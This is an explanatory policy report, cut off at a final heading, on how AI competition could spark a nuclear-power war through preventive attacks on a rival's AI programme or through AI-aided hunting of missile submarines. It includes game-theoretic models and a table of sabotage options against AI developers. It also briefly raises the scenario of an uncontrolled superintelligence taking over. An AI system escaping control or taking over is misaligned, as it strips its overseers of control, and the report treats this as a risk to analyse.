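# How AI could cause an unintended great-power war: preventive attack and the detection of missile submarines

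## Background: nuclear retaliation, missile submarines and unintended war

An unintended great-power war is a war between major states that none of them wanted. Analysts have described two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one between nuclear-armed states. In the first, a government fears that a rival is close to building a very powerful AI system and attacks while it still can. In the second, AI helps navies find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, or the states that own the submarines come to believe it does, and those states lose confidence that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Judging either idea requires some knowledge of how nuclear deterrence works and how wars escalate.

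### Why a state that can retaliate is dangerous to attack

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the victim would still have weapons left to retaliate with. A hundred nuclear missiles give a state little protection if its enemy knows where they all are and could destroy them in a single surprise attack, which strategists call a disarming strike. In a crisis, the missiles may even provoke an attack, because the enemy gains by striking first and the owner has reason to fire them before it loses them. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) describes this "use-or-lose" pressure as a particular danger in new nuclear states, whose small arsenals often could not survive an attack.

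Suppose that the enemy cannot find ten of the hundred. It can still destroy ninety, but the other ten could destroy ten of its cities, and hardly any gain from the attack would be worth that. The owner can also wait when a warning might be false, without losing its ability to retaliate. This ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force is called second-strike capability. It depends on how many weapons would survive, and only loosely on how many a state owns. Mendenhall (2018) points out in *Fluid Foundations* that even thousands of bombs and missiles cannot make retaliation credible if an enemy can locate and destroy all of them at once.

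Many scholars concluded that two states with secure second strikes have little reason to fight or even to compete hard, a view known as the theory of the nuclear revolution. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four recent books, presents the critics' case that nuclear-armed states still compete. The review also finds that the books support one part of the theory, which is that the fear of a conflict escalating against everyone's wishes does restrain states that are vulnerable to each other.

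### Why the weapons went to sea

The United States and Russia spread their long-range nuclear weapons over land-based missiles, bomber aircraft and submarines, known together as the nuclear triad. Missile silos are fixed, and satellites can photograph them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly survey of arsenals, reports that a single missile carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target, could threaten as many as ten silos. Bombers are exposed on their airfields. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, leaving about 60 of a fleet of about 67.

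A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and stays hidden at sea. The United States first deployed them in 1960, when reconnaissance aircraft and satellites were beginning to reveal what was on land. Mendenhall recounts that in 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, commissioned a study called STRAT-X to work out how American missiles could best survive a first strike. The study considered 124 proposals, including missiles on trucks, railcars, barges and the seabed. Only two of the 124 were sea-based, but the final recommendations were two for land and two for sea. The government eventually developed only the Navy's submarine missile, which became Trident, the missile that American and British submarines carry today. The underlying reason was that seawater hides submarines. Radar barely penetrates it, and only sound travels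 far enough through it to be of much use in a long-range search.

Missile submarines must stay hidden to deter an attack, but that is not enough. According to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a substantial number of boats must also keep operating through a crisis or a war and be able to receive a launch order at any time. The owner must trust that the boats will survive, and the adversary must believe it too. A submarine force can therefore lose some of its value if either government comes to doubt this, even if the boats are no easier to find. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, while Mendenhall thinks it highly plausible that the ocean will become transparent, meaning that submarines could be readily detected.

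### How far each country relies on submarines

Some countries rely on missile submarines a good deal more than others. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. New START, the last treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

| Country | Missile submarines | Warheads for submarines | Compared with | Share |
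|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | about 970 | 1,670 deployed strategic warheads | 58% |
| Russia | 13 | about 704 | 1,796 deployed strategic warheads | 39% |
| Britain | 4 | 120 | 120 operationally available warheads | 100% |
| France | 4 | 240 | 290 warheads in the stockpile | 83% |
| China | 6 | 72 | 620 warheads in the stockpile | 12% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because those for the United States and Russia are based on strategic (long-range) warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, while those for France and China are based on the whole stockpile. The American number is fairly firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that 12 operational submarines carry around 1,000 warheads and that the other two are in overhaul.

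The numbers at sea are even smaller. Britain has had no nuclear-armed aircraft of its own since 1998. It usually has one submarine on patrol with about 40 warheads, so an enemy that could follow that submarine would be following every British warhead at sea. China, by contrast, keeps most of its warheads in storage and most of its launchers on land. Its submarines now patrol almost continuously, but outsiders are unsure whether they carry nuclear warheads on those patrols.

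Stefanick writes that American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean and need no escort. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, defended sea areas near home, because American attack submarines (SSNs, built to hunt ships and other submarines) could detect them as they leave port.

### Finding a submarine is different from seeing a launch

Early-warning satellites detect missile launches with infrared sensors that register the heat of a rocket motor. China's can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite. A large missile rising out of the sea gives off the same kind of heat, but this does not reveal the submarine's position before it fires.

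Detecting a submarine's launch by satellite doesn't prevent a second strike, because the missiles are already in the air. A submarine that has fired only some of its missiles has revealed its position and may lose the rest. But to disarm an enemy, an attacker must find nearly all of its submarines at roughly the same time, before they fire. The worry is that AI could help with this search.

### Preventive and preemptive attack, and three kinds of escalation

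This report distinguishes preventive attacks from preemptive ones, although newspapers use the two words interchangeably. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, with no enemy attack imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. In 1983 the Soviet Union mobilised forces after mistaking a NATO exercise for preparations for a nuclear first strike, as the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg recalls in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024). Had Moscow attacked, the attack would have been preemptive even though NATO was not about to strike, because the category depends on what the attacker believes.

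Escalation, in the definition of Morgan and colleagues, is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. They sort it by what the actor intended:

- Deliberate escalation is a step up that the actor means as one. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple Britain's war economy, and brought the United States into the war.
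- Inadvertent escalation follows from an act that the actor chose without foreseeing how the enemy would take it. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, give the case of General Douglas MacArthur, whose drive to the Yalu River on the Chinese border in late 1950 led China to intervene in Korea.
- Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody intended, such as a collision between aircraft or a bomb on the wrong target. The American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was an accident of this sort, though the quarrel went no further than diplomacy.

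Inadvertent escalation is hard to guard against because thresholds exist in people's minds and an opponent may not know what they are. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site for purely practical reasons. The Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of the new weapon as a major escalation.

The two AI scenarios are "accidental" only in a loose sense, because neither needs a malfunction, a stray missile or a machine that starts a war by itself. People choose to sabotage a rival's AI programme, or to send attack submarines into a bastion, but they do not intend the war that follows. Strictly speaking, most of the danger is inadvertent escalation, with some deliberate escalation once the other side begins to respond.

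### Do wars start by accident?

Some historians and political scientists think the idea of an unintended war is a mistake. For his book *The Causes of War*, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found hardly any that he would call unintended. "No wars are unintended or 'accidental,'" he wrote. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply his argument to Taiwan. They argue that a mishap can serve as a pretext for war, but that leaders go to war when they believe it will win them something peace cannot. The Belgrade bombing and the fatal collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001 both angered Beijing, but neither brought a serious risk of war. On this reading, even the war of 1914 fits the pattern, because one government after another expected to win quickly.

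Lin-Greenberg reaches a similar conclusion from crises that did not lead to war. He argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders who see that one is likely look for ways to avoid it. For example, when Soviet air defences shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962 without Moscow's approval, President Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University is more worried. According to StratNews Global, he considers a "war of chance", set off by miscalculation, the most likely danger in the Taiwan Strait. He reasons that policy can deter a war that a government chooses, but the risk of miscalculation is much harder to remove.

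The sceptics are probably right that a collision or a computer fault would not start a great-power war unless a government wanted one or could see no way to avoid it. But the AI scenarios do not depend on such an accident starting a war, and they are consistent with what the sceptics concede. Blainey allowed that the length and bloodiness of a war are often unintended. Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders misjudge one another's thresholds. When Israel attacked Iran's embassy in Damascus in April 2024, Israeli officials expected a minor response, but Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones. Pottinger and Turpin grant that states sometimes go to war to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability, citing the attacks on Iraq in 1981 and 2003.

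Kennedy held back because he feared that air strikes could start a nuclear exchange, and he would not lose his deterrent by doing nothing that day. Leaders find it easier to hold back when waiting is safe. In both AI scenarios, a government has come to think that waiting is more dangerous than acting, and the Cold War's few crises provide rather little evidence of how such a government would behave.

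### AGI, superintelligence and the two paths to war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions vary in detail. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), each contributor could choose a definition, and most add that the system must act with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all strategically important tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others.

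Experts disagree about whether AI could ever give a country such a lead over a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, a contributor to the collection, argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government might attack out of fear of something that was never possible.

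The first path to war starts from that fear. One state pulls ahead in AI, and a rival expects it to reach AGI or superintelligence first. The rival believes that no promise the leader could make now would bind it once it had such power. It decides that attacking the leader's data centres, or the people and supplies they depend on, to delay the leader's progress would be less dangerous than waiting. It intends the attack to be limited and perhaps deniable. The leader finds out who did it and hits back harder than the rival expected, and the two nuclear powers are then at war.

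The second path can begin without an attack. Better sensors, and AI that picks faint signals out of ocean noise, make missile submarines easier to find, or persuade their owner that they are. The owner starts to doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and puts its other nuclear forces on higher alert. If a conventional war then breaks out, enemy attack submarines hunting for warships may come across a missile submarine and sink it. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote about this kind of danger in 1991. The owner could not tell whether the loss was incidental to the conventional fighting or the start of a strike meant to destroy its nuclear forces, and it would have to decide quickly whether to use its remaining nuclear weapons.

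## How a rival's progress in AI could make attacking now look better than waiting

A war over AI would hurt both sides, so a government alarmed by a rival's progress has good reason to try for a deal first. The rival could, for example, share the technology or accept limits on its use. "Rationalist Explanations for War", a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why states sometimes fight even though a deal would leave both better off. His explanation, though not written about AI, is the main theoretical reason to think that progress in AI could cause a war.

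### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains Fearon's puzzle with two invented countries. Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. Fighting is destructive, so both would do better if Weakville handed over 80% of what is in dispute. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might still fight.

Private information is one reason two governments may fail to reach a peaceful settlement. Each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over its military parades more than once to make its air force look larger. If both governments think they would probably win a war, they may find no terms that satisfy them both.

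The other is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is stronger. A state that breaks a treaty usually suffers some harm, because other countries trade and cooperate with it less. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would escape even this, since by definition nobody could punish it. A rival might gladly accept the other side's superintelligence if the owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. An attack is tempting because no such guarantee is available.

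### A worked example

Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed the argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). He showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets from the other. A simple version of the model needs four numbers:

- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- p' is its chance of winning later, after the rival has grown stronger.
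- c is what a war would cost it, as a share of what is at stake.
- δ is the weight its leaders put on the future, which leaves 1 − δ for the present.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c, because the war settles the matter for good. If it waits, the rising state makes the offers. The most that the rising state can hand over today is everything at stake, which is worth 1 − δ. Later it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point. That is p' − c, or nothing if a war would by then cost more than it was likely to win. The declining state therefore fights when

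p − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p' − c)

Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning a war now and a one in ten chance later (p = 0.5 and p' = 0.1), a war would cost it 30% of the stakes (c = 0.3), and its leaders care mostly about the future (δ = 0.9). War gives it 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Waiting gives it 0.1 today and nothing afterwards, even though the rising state has offered everything that can be handed over now, so it attacks. A permanent guarantee of a fifth of the stakes would have been enough to keep the peace and would have left the rising state with the other four fifths, but the rising state cannot make that promise believable.

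In reality nobody knows whether AI will shift power this much. Let q be the probability, in the declining state's judgement, that the shift is real. If it is not, the state will be as strong later as it is now, and can still expect p − c, or 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.2, and this drops below the 0.2 from war once q passes about 44%. So the leaders can think that the rival's AI will probably come to nothing much and still prefer to attack. How sure they need to be depends heavily on what they expect the war to cost:

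| Cost of war, as a share of the stakes | How likely the shift must seem before war pays |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 44% |
| 0.35 | 63% |
| 0.40 or more | war never pays |

If c is larger than p, attacking is worse than waiting whatever the other numbers are, because fighting is then worth less than nothing and waiting is always worth something. Most wars between nuclear powers would presumably be of this kind. A government that was sure of nuclear retaliation should not attack, however much it feared the rival's AI.

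But retaliation might not look certain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a rival of the United States might expect a limited attack, with cyber or conventional weapons, to lead to no more than a limited war, and so prefer the risk of escalation to the certainty of an American superintelligence. Suppose its leaders think nuclear war is ten times as bad as losing everything at stake, and expect to lose 10% of the stakes from the limited attack itself. A 2% chance of nuclear war raises their total expected loss to 30%, the figure in the example, and the attack still looks worthwhile. A 4% chance raises it to 50% and rules the attack out. No government can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points, so an attack that looked sensible to its leaders could easily be a mistake.

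### Four conditions for a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked out what would push a state towards attacking. RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, has since published a revised version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the paper's four main variables: the expected shift in power, how effectively it could be prevented, the cost of preventing it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

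The expected shift includes the size of the gap between p and p', how fast it opens and how long it lasts. According to the revised paper, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind has time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it caused a very sudden leap in military power and could also defeat a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, they argue, other states would keep up or see the danger early enough to interfere.

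In the worked example, the attack stops being worthwhile if p, its chance of success, falls to 40% or less. Success is also harder to define in practice than in the model, where war settles the matter for good. A rival whose data centres are destroyed can build new ones, and its researchers still know how to train the models. The attack may gain only a delay, which is worth much less unless the attacker can use the time to catch up or negotiate. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is so large and varied.

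How much an attacker stands to lose depends heavily on the kind of attack. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous, whereas a state might lose almost nothing by sabotage if nobody traced it. Mueller observes that when an attacker stands to lose little, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to make an attack worth trying. The model does not capture this case well, because a state that gets away with sabotage also keeps the benefits of peace.

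The danger of nuclear war does not always deter governments either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again to avoid falling decisively behind.

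The remaining factor is the inevitability of conflict, which in the RAND paper includes both an expected war and an expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. In the model, the rising state takes everything it can. A leader who doubts this can multiply the probability that power will shift by the probability that the rival will exploit the shift. If the leader estimates these at 70% and 60%, the result is 42%, just short of the 44% that would justify war in the example. A leader who already expects a war over Taiwan would put the second probability higher. Mueller recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same.

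### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Most discussion of preventive attack concerns a state that is behind. Burdette and Demelash also considered the opposite case, in which a state has already developed AGI and attacks to stop others from getting it. After examining three scenarios, they concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

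To see why, suppose that the state in the worked example has AGI and a 90% chance of winning a war now, and expects this to fall to 50% once its rival catches up. The fall is still 40 percentage points, and the cost of war and the weight on the future are unchanged. But attacking now becomes the better choice as soon as the state thinks the shift is more than about 11% likely, because it has so much more to gain by fighting while it is strong. It would also have less reason to doubt the power of AGI, having seen it at work. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, and a nuclear-armed rival would be a much more dangerous target than the Soviet Union was then.

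The revised paper keeps both conclusions but compares the chances of preventive "attacks" in the two cases, whereas the first version compared the chances of preventive "war". It still describes only war as unlikely. This does not imply that sabotage or a small strike is unlikely, and either could start a war that the attacker did not intend.

### What leaders believe about AI

All of these quantities are a few leaders' estimates. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but he argues that the true date matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect. He lists four powers that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI: offensive weapons that nobody could resist, near-perfect defence against a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. The US government has little control over whether foreign leaders believe such claims, because AI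 companies make bolder ones more often to attract investment.

There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect what officials would do. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and were ready to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences. But the result fits Mueller's argument, since the participants faced the same scenario and disagreed because they understood the technology differently.

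Well-informed people disagree widely about how likely a country that developed superintelligence alone would be to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks the chance is better than even. A reader who had studied the question replied that it was below 10%, because reliably defeating a nuclear deterrent would be so hard. Fearon also doubted in 2025 that AGI could reliably defeat one. In the worked example, a government that was sure its rival would reach superintelligence would attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate and hold back if it accepted the reader's.

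Rendall and colleagues suspect that most politicians will agree with the reader, or will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make a preventive war less likely, but would also lead governments to neglect other dangers from AI. Clark sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments. Their job includes explaining how powerful AI may become, but the leaders they convince most may also be the most willing to attack.

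### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Two contributors to the same collection disagree about which conditions would make leaders most likely to misjudge. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is uncertainty in the years before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, and so assume the worst. She compares this with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress could be safer, provided that rivals can follow it through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how an opponent would react in a crisis.

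Miles Brundage thinks the problem is that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War, by contrast, became fairly stable only after governments had spent many years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, along with the diplomacy and military contacts to support them. A government might come to believe it had very little time before a point of no return, and attack on incomplete information.

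Kreps and Brundage assume very different timelines. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Shortening the ambiguous period looks attractive if Kreps is right about the date, because the period will be long, but it will be short anyway if Brundage is right.

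Better information lowers q and makes war less likely if a rival's AI is less powerful than a government feared, but it pushes q towards 100% if the rival really is about to pull away. Rendall and colleagues expect the temptation to attack to be especially strong if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. Uncertainty can hold leaders back in such a case. According to the summary of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear, but it could also strengthen the pressure for preventive action.

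Kreps's argument is therefore most convincing about false alarms, where secrecy could cause a war over a lead that did not exist, and weaker if the lead is real. She also admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, so the openness her argument requires may be hard to achieve. On either view, rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

### What a rival could see in late 2026

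Progress since 2025 has been closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's, and much of it is public. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

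A foreign government could also read that OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company repeated that aim in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, and said it had already met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern". In November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that its agents could complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They did much worse at some kinds of work, such as writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeeded 25% of the time. The 2028 date may be too optimistic, but a worried rival could treat it as something like a deadline.

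Neither trend shows by itself that the balance of power is shifting. If two countries both double their time horizon every 3.6 months, and one is six months behind, its models will always handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. But if the leader's doubling time fell by half while the other country's stayed the same, the ratio would grow from about three to about ten within six months. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) review of the arguments, describes how this might happen. The first group to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, because each improvement would help it make the next. A longer time horizon does not translate directly into military power, but a rival would probably watch for this kind of widening gap.

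A rival's progress in AI would be hard to see from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its computing power. But Delaney notes that they cannot tell which algorithms are running there or how capable the resulting models are, and that judging this will get harder if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Brundage adds that one country may be operating a data centre on another's territory, and that better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same hardware. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they would count planes or missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. This is Fearon's problem of private information, which adds to the commitment problem. Spies inside the leading companies would reduce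 this problem of private information, but their reports might alarm their government more.

### Why China might prefer to follow

Chinese leaders may have less interest in stopping American progress than the theory implies. Mueller suggests that they might choose a "fast follower" strategy, in which they let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy or steal the results, and count on putting AI to better practical use. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would damage the source of the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

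Rendall and colleagues find no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and nothing like the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a two-country race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Governments can hide their intentions, so this evidence is only suggestive. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

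A country can follow the leader in AI only as long as it can get hold of what the leader has made. Brundage thought in 2025 that this would be fairly easy, because AI companies were years away from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. He expected that other countries would not be far behind by default, and that their main handicap would be a shortage of computing power. So if American companies learned to protect their models properly, China would lose one of its reasons for not attacking them.

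Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is, it keeps the project secret, or its adversaries believe they can still win. They consider secrecy practically impossible at the scale required. A fast follower is similar to the adversaries in the third situation, because it accepts being behind for now and expects to catch up. If the leader's progress accelerated sharply, the follower might suddenly lose that confidence and would then have little time to decide what to do.

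### Would fear of a shared disaster slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that the leader would not slow down voluntarily, even though a badly controlled superintelligence would be a disaster for its maker as well. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the system works, and both suffer the same catastrophe if it does not.

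In a simplified example, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 5, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of 300 for each side. A player who deploys first can expect 50 − 150 − 5 = −105, while a player who lets the rival deploy can expect −150. Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 45. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the results would be −1,455 and −1,500. Going first would still be better by 45, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys first.

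Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it turns more deployments into expected losses without giving either player a reason to wait. Tan also concludes that smaller AI disasters would not serve as a warning, since the winner would still take everything.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing is doubtful. A nuclear-armed loser would probably still have its deterrent, and Rendall and colleagues mention the argument that espionage could quickly wipe out a lead. Giving the loser something weakens the incentive to go first, and Tan proposes sharing the prize as one way to close the suicide region. In the simplified example, though, going first is still better by 20 if the loser gets half as much as the winner, and the advantage disappears only when the loser gets 90% as much.

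The model relies more heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy in any case. Suppose instead that if one side waits, the rival might not deploy either, in which case both get zero. With the original numbers, waiting is better unless the rival is more than 70% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that threshold rises to 97%. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger one now favours waiting.

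Tan accepts that the starting point matters. The model describes a race already under way, and Tan contrasts it with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of whether to race at all. They found that mutual restraint could be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman believe that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

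The players in Tan's model can deploy or wait, but a real government could also try to stop its rival. If it thinks the rival will deploy regardless of the danger, it has a reason to attack that is unrelated to the commitment problem. The IAPS review lists the possibility that the United States fails to control its own superintelligence, which then takes over. An American promise to use superintelligence kindly would not reassure a Chinese government that feared this, even if it believed the promise. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang appeal to both the fear of domination and the fear of lost control in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

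## How an attack on an AI programme could be carried out and grow into a war

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme could try to damage it secretly over the internet or fire missiles at its buildings. Sabotage, assassination and attacks on suppliers fall between these extremes. More destructive attacks generally delay the programme longer, but they are harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

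### What an attacker could target

An advanced AI programme depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them, a very large supply of electricity and people who know how to train models. The trained models are files, so attackers can copy or corrupt them. Oscar Delaney's IAPS review ranks the possible attacks from least to most severe as cyberattacks, deniable sabotage, repeated assassinations, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. The nuclear options include exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a large part of a continent. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the most severe methods than the least severe ones.

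The delays below are rough judgements, because no government has openly attacked a leading AI programme in order to slow it down.

| Target and means | Visibility | Ease of tracing the attacker | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and training software, by cyberattack | May go unnoticed for months | Slow, often without public proof | Days to months |
| Power or network supply, by sabotage | The outage is obvious but its cause may not be | Hard if the saboteurs are local | Weeks to months |
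| Researchers, by assassination | Obvious after several deaths | Easy to guess, hard to prove | Uncertain, probably short |
| Data centres, by missile or drone | Obvious at once | Usually easy | Months or years for the site, less for the programme |
| Chip plants, by missile | Obvious at once | Usually easy | Years, but with little effect at first |
| Electronics over a wide area, by nuclear explosion | Obvious at once | Easy, from the missile launch | Years |

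A cyberattack is the easiest kind of attack to deny, but it may achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so crashing a training run might set them back only a few days. Secretly corrupting the model would do more harm, because a developer that lost confidence in it might have to throw away months of work. Delaney suggests that China could achieve some of this effect merely by claiming to have planted malicious code, since the United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with sensitive military tasks.

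Destroying a data centre delays the whole programme only if the developer cannot continue the work elsewhere. Delaney thinks computing power is currently centralised enough to be relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Developers could train models underground or spread the work over many sites, but the preparations would take time and money, and the rival might catch up in the meantime.

The appeal of attacking chip plants is that a new one takes years to build. But the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips supply nearly everyone, so the attacker would suffer too. The leader could also keep using the chips already in its data centres to finish the model that had alarmed its rival. Killing researchers might not stop the programme either, because thousands of people in several countries now have the relevant knowledge.

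### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), or deterrence by the threat of sabotage, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of their argument, describes means of sabotage ranging from covert operations against training runs to physical damage. Because they consider sabotage fairly easy, they believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

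MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it has happened, and a government that deters successfully never has to carry it out. Sabotage under MAIM is supposed to stop a rival from getting what it wants, and because the rival's programme advances a little every week, a government may have to prove that it can and will interfere. Even a version of MAIM that worked would therefore probably involve some real attacks.

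Delaney restates the argument as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China will expect to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will attack, and the attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
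3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war.

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also conclude that the safest likely course is for both countries to develop AI slowly while each remains able to sabotage the other, and that governments should try to make this arrangement more stable. A reader could accept the first conclusion, which is a forecast, and still think the arrangement too dangerous to encourage.

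Delaney gives the premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which together make the forecast about 25% likely. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. Refusing might only mean repairing the damage and carrying on, but an unintended war would most easily grow from this outcome. The 17% excludes attacks that fail to cause six months' delay, any of which could also provoke retaliation.

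### Whether China would see the danger in time

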